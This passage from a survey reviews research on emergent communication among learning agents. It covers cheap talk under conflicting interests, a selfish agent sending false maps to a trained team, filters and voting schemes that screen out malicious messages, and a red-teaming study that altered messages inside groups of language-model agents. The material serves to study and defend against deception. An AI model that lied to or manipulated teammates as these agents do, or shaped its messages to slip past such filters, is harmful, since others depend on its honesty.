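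Selfish agents earned only their own reward, and "prosocial" agents earned the sum of both rewards. The table gives the joint reward as a share of the maximum possible:

| Channel | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Free symbols | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Visible proposals | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents used visible proposals to reach fairly even splits. With free symbols they did no better than with no channel, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol. Cao and colleagues also trained a classifier to recover each agent's private values from the messages, a task where guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right 21% and 25% of the time for the two selfish agents. With prosocial agents, it was right 81% of the time for the agent that moved second but only 26% for the agent that moved first, so the second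 agent had become the speaker and the first the listener.

Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge. They cited Crawford and Sobel as showing that agents should not be expected to communicate once their interests diverge by a finite amount. This overstates the theorem, which predicts uninformative messages only when the divergence is large. The experiment also compared only two reward schemes, so it could not show how much agents' interests can conflict before they stop communicating.

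Another of their experiments, on reputation, trained one selfish agent against a community of one prosocial and nine selfish agents. When the agent moved first and proposals were visible, it took 81% of its possible reward from the prosocial partner if partners were anonymous, and 96% if they had name tags. Recognising partners helps an agent punish liars, but it also helps the agent find the partners that are easiest to exploit.

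### A game with adjustable conflict

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, built a game in which they could set exactly how much the interests of a sender and a receiver conflict. The sender sees its own target, a random point on a circle, and sends one symbol. The receiver sees only the symbol and picks a point on the circle. The receiver's target lies $b$ degrees further round than the sender's, and neither agent sees it directly. Each agent's loss is the shortest angle between the chosen point and its own target. For example, if $b$ is 30° and the sender's target is at 100°, the receiver's target is at 130°. If the receiver picks 120°, the sender's loss is 20 and the receiver's is 10.

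At $b = 0°$ the agents want the same thing. At $b = 180°$ their targets are on opposite sides of the circle, so their losses always add up to 180° and they are in pure conflict. If the receiver learns nothing from the message, its choice is on average 90° from each target, whatever the bias. An agent therefore benefits from the channel if its average loss is below 90°, and would be better off without the channel if its average loss is above 90°.

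The agents were small networks with two hidden layers. The sender learned by trial and error with REINFORCE. The receiver learned from the gradient of its own loss, but unlike in DIAL, this gradient did not flow back into the sender. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested seven levels of bias, from 0° to 180° in steps of 30°. At each level they tried 100 random combinations of training settings, such as learning rates, layer sizes and vocabulary size, which makes a negative result more credible. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

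Selfish agents learned to communicate without any special reward for it. The lowest total loss rose steadily as the bias increased. At biases of about 120° and above, the transfer of information was erratic and negligible, and at 180° the messages were uninformative after some early instability. Although the agents generally never settled on a fixed code, they kept their losses well below the baseline at lower biases.

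This agrees with the direction that Crawford and Sobel predicted, but total loss is an imperfect measure of information. The targets are $b$ degrees apart, so the two losses add up to at least $b$ wherever the receiver points. Even with perfect information, the total would rise from 0 to 120 as the bias rose from 0° to 120°, so part of the increase comes from the game itself. The result at 120° is more informative, because the agents could have reduced the total from 180 to 120 but barely reduced it.

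### When the receiver benefits and the sender does not

Noukhovitch and colleagues then replaced the symbols with a single real number. The sender's network produced the mean and variance of a bell curve, and the message was a random draw from it. This clearly improved total loss, and the agents seemed to communicate well even at 120° and 150°, where discrete symbols had failed.

But at these biases the receiver hit its own target almost exactly, which left the sender with an individual loss close to $b$, or about 120 and 150, compared with 90 if there had been no channel. The receiver had worked out the sender's target from the message and then used that information against the sender's interest. This is manipulation that benefits the receiver. At a bias of 60°, the same behaviour would give the sender a poor share of the benefit, but its loss of 60 would still be lower than with no channel.

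A sender that learned well would not let this continue, because it could get back to 90 by sending pure noise. In an experiment in the paper's appendix, the network produced the logarithm of the variance instead of the variance itself, while messages were still real numbers. Manipulation became much rarer, and at high biases the agents also performed much better overall. The fault was therefore probably in how the sender learned, not in continuous messages themselves. Some runs with discrete symbols at 120° and 150° also showed manipulation.

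Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that information transfer counts as communication only if both agents benefit. This test is stricter than measuring total reward, and it requires comparing each agent's reward with its reward when there is no channel. It does not test honesty, because deception that benefits both agents would pass.

Researchers also need a single number for choosing the best of many training runs, and here the authors prefer the sum of the squared losses. Suppose the receiver picks a point between the two targets, at a distance $x$ from the sender's. The losses are $x$ and $b - x$, which always add up to $b$, so the plain sum cannot distinguish a fair split from an unfair one. The squares can:

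$$x^2 + (b-x)^2 = 2\left(x - \frac{b}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{b^2}{2}$$

This is smallest at $x = b/2$, halfway between the targets. At $b = 120°$ the outcomes compare as follows:

| Outcome | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 60 | 60 | 120 | 7,200 |
| Receiver takes everything | 120 | 0 | 120 | 14,400 |
| No communication | 90 | 90 | 180 | 16,200 |

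The even split scores best on the squared measure, but the manipulated outcome still scores better than silence for any bias below about 127° when the measure is calculated from average losses, as it is here. Noukhovitch and colleagues call the measure a heuristic and warn that the run it selects may still involve manipulation, so one also has to check each agent's loss against 90.

### The negotiation game again

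The same team returned to Cao and colleagues' game to find out why selfish agents had not used the free symbols. The original code was not public, so the team rebuilt the game with help from Cao and colleagues. Visible proposals again led to fairly even splits. With no channel, one agent again took nearly everything, but this time it was the agent that moved first, not second as in the original.

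The result for free symbols did not replicate. In the original experiment, the agents unpredictably took turns claiming all the items, so their shares were roughly even on average. In the replication, adding the symbols changed almost nothing, and the first mover still took nearly everything. Several weeks of work did not resolve the difference.

To test whether the agents had failed to communicate because inventing a code was too hard, Noukhovitch and colleagues gave them a ready-made one. Each message now contained the sender's actual proposal, and the sender only had to decide which parts to hide. An agent that gained from openness could easily learn to hide nothing. The second mover did learn to reveal its proposals, but the first mover hid its own, because it took nearly everything when proposals were hidden and only about half when they were visible. The first mover had therefore learned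 to avoid communicating, which had looked like a failure to learn how.

The researchers then changed how the game ended. Originally, an agent could accept an offer with a simple signal, even without seeing the offer, and the second mover had learned to accept any offer. Under the new rule, the game ended only when an agent repeated the proposal its opponent had just made. Agents without a channel could rarely match a proposal they had not seen, so both did badly. With free symbols, both earned more than they did without a channel. Their rewards remained low and somewhat erratic, but selfish agents had learned to use cheap talk in a game where they had previously failed.

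The new rule removed the first mover's advantage, but it also gave the agents a strong shared interest in coordinating, since neither could earn anything until their proposals matched. The experiment therefore supports the claim that cheap talk emerges when silence is bad for both sides. It does not show that selfish agents could have learned to use the symbols under the original rules.

Talk can also achieve only a limited amount while the rewards stay the same. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calculates this limit for a version of chicken, a game in which each of two drivers wants the other to swerve. The best joint outcome is worth a combined 12 points, but no equilibrium reaches it. Players who randomise independently get a combined 9.33 in equilibrium. Coordinating through a shared random signal raises this to at most 10.5, which closes less than half of the gap to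 12.

Binding promises change the game, which is partly why Cao and colleagues' visible proposals worked. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu and Subramanian, 2025) developed the idea further. Its agents can propose future plans and choose whether to commit to them, and they learn by reinforcement when to do so. In difficult mixed-motive tasks, these agents earned more and learned faster than agents trained with comparable methods.

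### Simple learners in Crawford and Sobel's game

The circular game has no known set of equilibria to compare with the agents' behaviour, so Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, used Crawford and Sobel's original game, with six possible states between 0 and 1. Each agent kept a table of the estimated value of every option, rather than using a neural network. It mostly chose the option with the highest estimate, and experimented less over time. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias.

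The agents nearly always ended up at or very close to an equilibrium. The mutual information between state and message fell as the bias rose. At intermediate biases it matched either the most or the second most informative equilibrium, and when it matched the second, the sender was nearly indifferent between the two. Condorelli and Furlan measured information directly, so their result avoids the problem with total loss in the circular game and is the better evidence that conflict reduces what learners tell each other.

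In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) kept a learning sender but gave it a receiver that always knows the sender's current rule and responds optimally. They proved that when the bias exceeds a small threshold, the sender does not settle into any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. In their simulations, which used 21 states and biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender's rule kept changing in a cycle.

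In each cycle, the sender uses the same message for all the highest states. In each lower state, it learns to send the message that belongs to a slightly higher state, because it would earn more reward if the receiver chose a higher action. As the messages shift, the sender gradually stops using the lowest one except when it experiments at random. The receiver then treats that message as uninformative and responds with an average action. This action gives the sender a good reward in middling states, so it starts to use the message there, and the inflation begins again.

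Both agents earned more on average than in the best of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria, even though the sender constantly exaggerated. The sender could not profit from exaggerating for long, because the receiver corrected for it immediately. In the continuous version of the game, either of these biases allows at most two messages with distinct meanings, but the learning sender came close to revealing each of the lower states exactly.

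The receiver's speed is also the main limitation of the result. A receiver that always knows the sender's current rule cannot be deceived in this model, however inflated the messages are. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that less information would get through if the receiver adapted more slowly than the sender. A slow receiver could also be deceived, because it would interpret messages by a rule the sender no longer used.

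The two studies reached different results on whether learning settles down, for at least two possible reasons. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver learned by trial and error like the sender, and their agents eventually stopped experimenting. Calvano and colleagues' sender always kept a small amount of random exploration, and its receiver took this into account. Both studies used small tables of values, so neither shows what large neural networks would do.

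### Rewarding influence, signalling and listening

Some researchers have tried to get communication started by paying agents for it. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave agents a bonus for changing what others did. They trained the part of the network that chose messages on

$$r = \alpha e + \beta c, \qquad c = \sum_j D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_j \mid m, s_j)\;\big\|\;p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big]$$

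where $e$ is the ordinary reward from the game and $c$ the influence bonus. For each listener $j$, the bonus compares the probabilities of its next actions $a_j$, given what it observes ($s_j$) and the message $m$, with the average probabilities over the messages the speaker might have sent. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the message makes no difference and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

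The researchers tested this in two games in which agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent cleans a river, and in Harvest, the apples run out if agents pick them too greedily. Groups with the bonus learned faster and collected more for most of training. In Cleanup, the best results came from training the messages on influence alone, with $\alpha = 0$.

Jaques and colleagues accepted that an agent might use its actions to influence others in uncooperative ways, but argued that messages are different. A listener can ignore a message, and it learns only from its own reward, so it should learn to respond only to messages that help it. In support, they found that the agents most influenced by messages tended to get more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But they calculated these correlations across 100 combinations of training settings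 and random seeds. Settings that made agents learn well could have raised both influence and reward, so the correlations are weak evidence that listening itself increased reward.

Noukhovitch and colleagues object that measures of influence cannot distinguish communication from manipulation. The objection applies to this formula, which has no term for whether a message is true or whom it helps. Suppose robot B would otherwise take the north or south corridor with equal probability, and A's message "north blocked" raises the probability of south to 90%. The divergence is about 0.53 bits whether or not the north corridor is blocked, so A gets the same bonus for a lie as for a true warning.

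The listener's freedom does limit this, but only if the listener can learn which messages to trust. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that their agents met repeatedly, so a liar would have lost its influence, and that this may not hold in a single encounter. Even with repeated encounters, a sender can keep its influence if it lies only occasionally, as Skyrms and Barrett's simulated monkeys did with their false alarms. The listener's freedom also protects only the listener. In the circular game with continuous messages, the sender's messages strongly affected the receiver, but the sender lost. An influence bonus there would have rewarded the sender for revealing information it should have kept to itself.

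The bonus also does not always get communication started. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues tested it in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using a cooperative task where the speaker and the listener each see a handwritten digit and the listener has to name the sum. It made no difference in any of 50 runs. They point out that a speaker can maximise its influence on a given listener while ignoring its own digit, so the bonus does not reward it for sending different messages for different digits. In *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents had to find a phone booth in a maze before they could send messages, and a reward for influence was not enough to lead them to it.

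Eccles and colleagues proposed two other incentives. The signalling incentive rewards the speaker for sending varied messages that depend on what it has observed. The listening incentive rewards the listener when its action probabilities differ from what they would be without the messages, an idea close to the causal influence of communication (CIC). Neither requires the messages to be useful. They are meant to give one agent a reason to use the channel, so that the other has something to learn from. The table shows the share of 50 runs in which useful communication emerged, both in the digit task and in Treasure Hunt, where one agent can see the treasure and only the other can reach it:

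| Incentive | Digit task | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

The first row shows how often agents fail to communicate even when their interests are identical. If selfish agents fail to communicate, that is therefore weak evidence that their conflicting interests are the cause, unless the same networks do communicate under a shared reward. Cao and colleagues and Noukhovitch and colleagues both made that comparison.

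Eccles and colleagues tested only cooperative tasks, and they warn that both incentives could make agents easier to exploit when interests conflict. A speaker rewarded for informative messages will reveal things an opponent can use, and a listener rewarded for reacting to messages will also react to lies. Eccles and colleagues suggest the danger may be smaller than it seems, because the incentives mainly help agents start using the channel. A designer could test this by removing the bonuses once the agents share a code and checking whether both still do better than they would with the channel closed.

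## Experiments that put a misleading sender into a cooperative team

Eccles and colleagues warned that agents trained to use a channel could become easy to exploit. An experimenter can test this by training a team on a shared reward, letting it develop a code, and then replacing one member with an agent that has other interests. Because the code already has a meaning when the newcomer arrives, the experimenter can compare the newcomer's messages with that meaning. This was not possible in the circular game, where the agents generally did not settle on a fixed code.

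### A selfish agent joins a trained team

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) put a misleading sender into a cooperative team in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their main task, six agents explore a random map of 24 by 24 cells, 40% of which are obstacles. An agent earns one point when it enters a cell that no agent has visited. It observes only nearby obstacles, its own position and the cells it has covered, so it needs messages to learn where the others have been.

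Each agent's network turns its observation into a vector, which the agent sends to every other agent within range. A graph neural network, which processes data along the links between agents, then combines the vectors. If $X$ holds all the vectors, one per row, a layer computes

$$X' = \sum_{k=0}^{K} S^k X H_k$$

where $S$ records which agents are in range of each other. The term with $k=0$ uses an agent's own vector, $k=1$ adds up the vectors of its neighbours, and $k=2$ adds up the totals that those neighbours received. The matrices $H_k$, which training adjusts, determine how the agent uses information from each distance. A further network turns the result into a move.

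If agents A, B and C stand in a line and only adjacent agents are in range, C still gets A's information through B. But it arrives as part of a sum that doesn't identify the senders, so C has no simple way to discount A's contribution. One agent's false message can therefore affect teammates it cannot reach directly.

Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained the whole team for 20 million steps to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. They then froze the team, gave one agent its own set of weights, and trained only that agent for another 40 million steps to maximise only its own return. Finally, they let the team resume training with the selfish agent present.

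The selfish agent's weights $\theta_n$ changed in the direction

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j} \nabla_{\theta_n} \log \pi_j(a_j \mid z)\, A_n\Big]$$

where $\pi_j(a_j \mid z)$ is the probability of agent $j$'s action given all the observations, and $A_n$ is how much better than expected the selfish agent did. The sum covers every agent because the selfish agent's messages affect what they all do. Suppose a teammate turns left and the selfish agent then earns more than expected. The update adjusts the selfish agent's messages so that the teammate turns left more often in similar situations. The formula contains no reward for lying and none for harming the team, whose returns it simply ignores.

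The update requires tracing a message's effect through the teammates' networks. DIAL did the same to make messages more helpful to the receiver, but here the tracing benefits the sender. An outsider who joined a real team would seldom have such detailed access to the other members.

### What the selfish agent gained and the team lost

Blumenkamp and Prorok tested two more tasks. In split coverage, agents earn points only in the right half of a map and have to reach it through a single gap. In path planning, 16 agents move through a small warehouse where only one can occupy a cell at a time, and each earns a point for every step it spends at its own goal. The table gives average returns per agent over 100 episodes:

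| | Coverage: team | Coverage: selfish | Split: team | Split: selfish | Paths: team | Paths: selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative, with messages | 67.1 | – | 52.9 | – | 29.1 | – |
| All cooperative, no messages | 63.2 | – | 38.9 | – | 22.4 | – |
| Selfish agent sends messages | 45.6 | 103.7 | 34.8 | 90.9 | 8.9 | 37.7 |
| Selfish agent cannot send | 58.6 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 27.6 | 28.0 | 17.8 |
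| After the team adapts | 60.8 | 32.9 | 50.8 | 10.4 | 27.1 | 5.6 |

In the coverage task, the selfish agent more than doubled its return by sending messages, from 45.5 to 103.7, while each teammate's return fell from 58.6 to 45.6. This comparison isolates the effect of access to the channel, because the agent is equally selfish in both cases. The drop from 67.1 is harder to interpret. Six agents averaging 67.1 would have covered about 403 cells, but the map has only about 346 free cells. The figure therefore looks like an average over five agents, in which case part of the drop comes from sharing the map with a sixth.

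The total number of cells covered hardly changed. Five teammates lost 13 points each, 65 in all, and the selfish agent gained 58. In split coverage, the team lost about 63 points and the selfish agent gained almost exactly as many. The messages moved points from the team to the selfish agent, as one would expect when an episode lasts long enough for the agents to visit nearly every cell.

The selfish agent did far more damage in path planning. It gained about 20 points, but its 15 teammates lost 19 points each, or more than 280 in total. An agent that clears its own way by sending misleading messages may leave many others stuck. The selfish agent's exact gain is uncertain because its return varied widely when it could not send messages (standard deviation 19.8), but the team's loss is much clearer.

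The channel had gained the cooperative coverage team only about 4 points per agent, much less than each teammate later lost to the selfish agent's messages. A designer who judges a channel only by how much it helps honest agents can therefore underestimate the damage it allows. This exchange would also fail the test that both parties must benefit.

Another experiment supports the view that competition caused the manipulation. Blumenkamp and Prorok put the selfish agent alone in one half of a divided map and the team in the other, with the channel still connecting them. The agent could no longer gain by keeping the others away from cells, and its messages made no difference to anyone's performance. Disregard for others was therefore not enough to produce manipulation unless the agents also competed for the same resource.

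### Decoding the messages

To find out what the messages conveyed, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network, an interpreter, to reconstruct an agent's observation from the vector it sent. They trained it only on messages from cooperative agents, so it learned how those agents encoded their observations. They then applied it to messages from both cooperative and selfish agents and scored its reconstructions by average precision, where 1 is perfect. In the coverage task, the score was 0.82 for cooperative agents and 0.29 for the selfish one. The corresponding scores were 0.66 and 0.11 in split coverage, and 1.00 and 0.32 in path planning.

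The decoded images show that the selfish agent sent false maps of the area it had covered and, in path planning, a false goal. Because the agent had the correct information and the code had an established meaning, these messages fit the definition of a lie. This approach is close to the method Skyrms and Barrett's account of meaning suggests.

The low scores alone would be weaker evidence, because an interpreter trained only on honest messages may produce a false-looking map from any unfamiliar vector, including pure noise. Blumenkamp and Prorok therefore trained a second interpreter on the output of the graph network, to recover each agent's estimate of what the whole team had covered. In one set of examples, its precision fell from 0.84 to 0.38 when the selfish agent could send messages. The messages had made the teammates' internal estimates less accurate, in addition to not following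 the code.

### How much freezing the team matters

Freezing the teammates' weights favours the selfish agent. It has 40 million steps to learn how to manipulate them, while they keep acting on its messages even after being misled thousands of times. The result is therefore closer to a worst case for a team with fixed weights than to a forecast for agents that all keep learning.

When the team could adapt, its coverage return rose to 60.8 and the selfish agent's fell to 32.9, less than it had earned without sending anything. Perhaps its movements no longer worked well because it had learned them among teammates that kept out of its way. But this stage favours the team, which was adapting to an opponent that had already finished learning. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides at once to future work, so their results do not show which side would eventually do better if both kept learning.

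Retraining is also of limited use once a team is deployed, because it takes millions of steps and the team has to be deceived before it can learn to resist. Most later work is on defences that a team can have in place before it meets a misleading sender. Many of these studies also assume a more hostile opponent, a saboteur that earns reward when the team does badly.

### Checking messages against one another

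*Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) presents a defence for the coverage task. Agents close together see much the same surroundings, so their honest messages should agree. A statistical model called a Gaussian process learns how similar two agents' messages should be, given their positions. Each receiver then estimates the probability that a neighbour is truthful and multiplies the neighbour's message by it, on a scale from 0, which removes the message, to 1, which leaves it unchanged.

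The reasoning follows Bayes' rule. Suppose a receiver initially thinks a neighbour is 90% likely to be honest. It then gets a message that an honest agent in that position would send 1% of the time and a dishonest one 20% of the time. The probability of honesty falls to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 0.31$$

and the message loses about two thirds of its influence.

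Mitchell and colleagues measured how much of the map the agents had covered after 58 steps, the time six agents would need to cover it all if none wasted a move. An honest team covered 71.9% without the filter and 70.4% with it, so the filter barely reduced coverage. One selfish agent that had trained without the filter reduced coverage to 44.5%, about the same as a group of agents that wandered semi-randomly and sent no messages. With the filter, coverage was 64.9%. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall to the selfish agent's poor contribution to the search rather than to its messages.

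A simpler defence, which replaced the sum of the incoming messages with their median, reduced the honest team's coverage to 50.9%. The median discards unusual messages, which are often the useful ones in a search because they come from agents that have seen something the others have not.

The filter did less well against an agent that had trained against it. Coverage fell to 56.5%, which was still better than with no filter and an agent unaware of the filter. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this weakness is unavoidable. If a filter has almost no effect on honest messages, a capable enough sender can get past it by making its messages similar enough to honest ones. They therefore argue for judging a filter by how much harm a sender can do while still passing it.

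The method needs neighbours with overlapping views and known relative positions, and it applies to messages that come directly from their senders, not to totals relayed through other agents. The designer must also set a maximum number of liars. In a separate test, eight agents pooled their observations to classify a scene. With two liars present, accuracy was 0.748 if the filter allowed for two and 0.578 if it allowed for only one. Allowing for too many liars had a smaller effect. With one liar present, allowing for three reduced accuracy only from 0.768 to 0.751.

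### Repairing suspicious messages

In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) tried to restore the original messages instead of giving suspicious messages less weight. A detector estimates whether each message is malicious, and a reconstructor replaces suspicious ones with an estimate of what the sender would have sent honestly. The opponent controls one team member's messages but leaves its movements unchanged, so only the messages can reveal the attack. The opponent's reward is the negative of the team's.

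Xue and colleagues tested three existing communication methods, each in a different task. In a hunting game, malicious messages reduced the team's return by 40% in one version and 33% in another, and the defensive filter brought it back close to its original level. In a simple traffic simulation, the messages lowered the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. A harder traffic task showed the same pattern, but results varied so much between runs that the recovery is uncertain. The filter worked poorly when either of its parts was disabled.

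They then froze the filter and let the attacker retrain. The team's return fell again in the two hunting games, by about 30% in one and 20% in the other. This matches Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment, where the side that could still learn had the advantage.

Xue and colleagues treated attack and defence as a zero-sum game to prepare for an attacker that adapts. Their method keeps a collection of attackers and filters. In each round, it computes an equilibrium in which each side uses a mixture of its current strategies, choosing each with a fixed probability. It then trains a new attacker against the filters' mixture and a new filter against the attackers' mixture, and adds both to the collection. The final defence is also a mixture of filters, which is harder to exploit than one fixed filter.

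Training against many attackers improved the defender's expected score in all six main tests, but only by about 2% to 11%. In the two hunting games, the score rose from 40.7 to 41.8 and from 31.9 to 35.4.

The filter learns from examples labelled as honest or malicious and from the original version of each altered message. A designer can produce these in simulation, but a team that meets a new kind of liar has no such labels. Xue and colleagues also trained the reconstructor to return honest messages unchanged, which should limit the harm from false alarms. Their main comparisons only cover teams under attack, so they do not measure how much the filter reduces an honest team's performance.

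Yu and colleagues, whose own defence is described below, raise a more basic objection to repairing messages. A message is useful because it contains something the receiver does not know, so if an attacker has replaced that information, the receiver may have nothing to recover it from.

### Voting over subsets of messages

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) proposed a defence that does not have to identify the misleading sender. During training, an agent learns to act on a small random subset of its messages. After training, it works out what it would do given each possible subset of that size. It then takes the most common of these actions, or the median if the action is a number such as a speed.

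With $N$ agents, each receives $N-1$ messages. If at most $C$ are corrupt and each subset contains $k$ messages, the clean subsets are in the majority when

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

Take nine agents, so that each receives eight messages, and let two of the eight be corrupt. There are 28 possible pairs, and 15 of them use only the six honest messages. That is a majority. There are 56 possible triples, but only 20 are clean. Larger subsets give the agent more information at once, but they are also more likely to include a corrupt message:

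| Messages per subset | Subsets | Clean | Containing a corrupt message | Clean majority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 28 | 15 | 13 | yes |
| 3 | 56 | 20 | 36 | no |

A clean majority is enough when the agent uses the median. If the 15 clean pairs all give speeds between 40 and 50 miles an hour and the other 13 all give 200, the two middle values of the 28 are still clean, so the median stays between 40 and 50. The median is safe only if every value within the clean range is safe. If some clean pairs give a left turn around a pillar and others give a right turn, the median could send the agent straight toward it.

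When the vote is among separate actions, having a majority of clean pairs is not enough, because those pairs may disagree. If eight of them favour north and seven favour south, the 13 corrupted pairs can make east win. Sun and colleagues therefore require the winning action to have more votes than there are subsets containing a corrupt message. With pairs, it needs at least 14 of the 28 votes, which guarantees that at least one clean pair supports it. With triples, it would need 37 of the 56. An agent can check this at every step if it knows the maximum number of messages that could be corrupt.

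The theorem guarantees only that the agent's return will be no lower than the worst it could get by acting on randomly chosen clean subsets. The agent may still do worse than it would with all the honest messages, because an action with 14 votes could have the support of all 13 corrupted pairs and only one clean pair, which might be the least informative one.

Sun and colleagues tested pairs in two simulations, a search for food and a stock-management problem, where the victim received eight or nine messages. Their strongest attackers learned to minimise the victim's reward. Against these, undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages, so an attacker can make a useful channel harmful. Agents that voted did about as well with one or two corrupt messages as with none. With three, the guarantee no longer applies, but they still did better than undefended agents.

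The defence has two drawbacks when nobody lies. Each vote uses only two messages, and in the experiments agents earned more reward with larger subsets when there was no attack. The agent must also run its network 28 times for every decision, or 36 times with nine messages. It can save time by sampling only some of the subsets, but the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability.

Voting also requires that most senders be honest and that their messages overlap enough to support similar actions. Assuming an honest majority is reasonable for a fixed team of robots, but the assumption would fail if one agent could register under several names or flood the channel with messages that each counted as a vote.

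### Weighting messages by their usefulness

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* that an agent should use its own observations to judge messages. If an agent receives a message that a target is at a spot it has just searched and found empty, it has good reason to doubt the message.

Their agent first scores each possible action from its own observations. Every message then adds to or subtracts from these scores, multiplied by a reliability weight between 0 and 1, and a higher total makes an action more likely. Suppose a robot has no preference between north and south. An honest message adds 1 to south and a false one adds 2 to north. With full weight on both, the robot chooses north with probability

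$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} \approx 0.73$$

If the false message gets a weight of 0.1, its contribution shrinks from 2 to 0.2, and the probability of north falls to 0.31. This adjustment is possible because the effect of each message is kept separate. An ordinary network mixes the messages together, which makes it hard to reduce the influence of just one.

The reliability estimator learns from labelled examples. Yu and colleagues label a message reliable if it favours the action the agent would most probably have chosen without interference, whether or not the message is true. A false message can therefore count as reliable, and a true but distracting one as unreliable. The defence protects the team's performance but doesn't enforce honesty, so it would let through deception that leaves the receiver's choice unchanged.

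They compared this weighting method with Sun and colleagues' voting, with adversarial training (in which agents meet altered messages during training), and with no defence. Each of the three tasks had five agents, and each message had some chance of being altered. The weighting method did best overall and did not noticeably reduce performance without an attack. Adversarial training helped under strong attacks but made agents slightly worse without them. Sun and colleagues had found adversarial training no better than no defence, so its value seems to depend on the attacks an agent faces.

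Voting did poorly even when nobody interfered, and one of the tasks shows why this can happen. Each agent knows where its own treasure is but cannot collect it, so it has to tell the others. Only one message contains that location, and most subsets of the messages leave it out. The redundancy that makes voting safe is missing from any task where agents communicate because they know different things.

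Yu and colleagues' method also has trouble with such messages. They list as a limitation that when a message contains unique information, the receiver has little to compare it with. The team did even better when they replaced the estimator with an idealized one that never misclassified a message, so errors in judging messages account for some of the remaining damage.

### Newer attacks and defences

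Receivers can also judge the sender instead of the message. In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, Piazza and Behzadan (2023) propose that agents decide whether another agent has been behaving cooperatively before they accept its messages. This would help against Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent, whose movements might reveal its aims, but it should help less against Xue and colleagues' attacker, which moves exactly as an honest teammate would.

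Some teams are fragile because they rely on a few communication channels. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) trains an adversary to find and block the most important channels, which forces the team to spread its communication across more of them. This made teams more robust in four tasks. Because the adversary blocks messages rather than falsifying them, the results are better evidence of robustness to lost messages than to false ones.

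*Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) improves attacks that alter the messages reaching a single agent by selecting the victim and the timing more carefully than earlier work did. The improvement was greatest in complex environments and against the more robust communication methods. Tests that pick a victim at random may therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

*Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Herald, an add-on for teams that have already been trained. Unlike Mitchell and colleagues' filter, Herald learns how each teammate's messages normally change over time. It predicts messages that go missing, and compares those that arrive with its predictions and with messages from other teammates. On a channel without losses or attacks, it passes every message on unchanged, so the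 team behaves as before.

Hu and colleagues tested the screening method in combat scenarios from the game StarCraft, on a channel that lost 90% of messages. Across five scenarios without an attacker, teams kept 92.1% of the win rate they had with perfect communication. The researchers then added altered messages in one scenario with six agents, and the screening restored much of the lost performance, even when attacks were more frequent than in training. However, they trained a separate screening network for each of three kinds of alteration and tested it on that same kind, so the results do not show how well a network would handle a kind it was not trained on.

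A partly false message can be better than none. When an attacker changed only 10 of a message's 33 fields, the team sometimes won more often without the screening than with it, and even more often than with no attack. Almost all the genuine messages were getting lost, so the 23 correct fields helped the team more than the 10 false ones hurt it.

Groups of language-model agents are also vulnerable to altered messages. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) changed the messages one agent in a group received and got the outcome they wanted more than 40% of the time in every setting, and more than 70% of the time in most. Groups accepted an unwanted addition to a program more readily than a changed answer to a multiple-choice question, probably because the program still did its original job.

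## Measuring whether agents signal and whether they listen

He and colleagues could tell that messages mattered because the group's output changed when they altered them. Researchers studying trained agents often relied on weaker evidence. They added a channel, saw that the reward rose or that the messages correlated with the agents' behaviour, and concluded that the agents were communicating. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that this conclusion can be wrong. They trained agents whose messages predicted their own next actions, but the agents receiving the messages hardly reacted to them.

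### Definitions of signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues split communication into two conditions. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does:

$$\bar m \not\perp \bar o \quad \text{or} \quad \bar m \not\perp \bar a$$

Here $\bar m$, $\bar o$ and $\bar a$ are the sequences of messages, observations and actions over a whole episode, and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". An agent shows positive listening if another agent can send at least one message $m$ for which

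$$\lVert \pi(o, \mathbf{0}) - \pi(o, m) \rVert_\tau > 0$$

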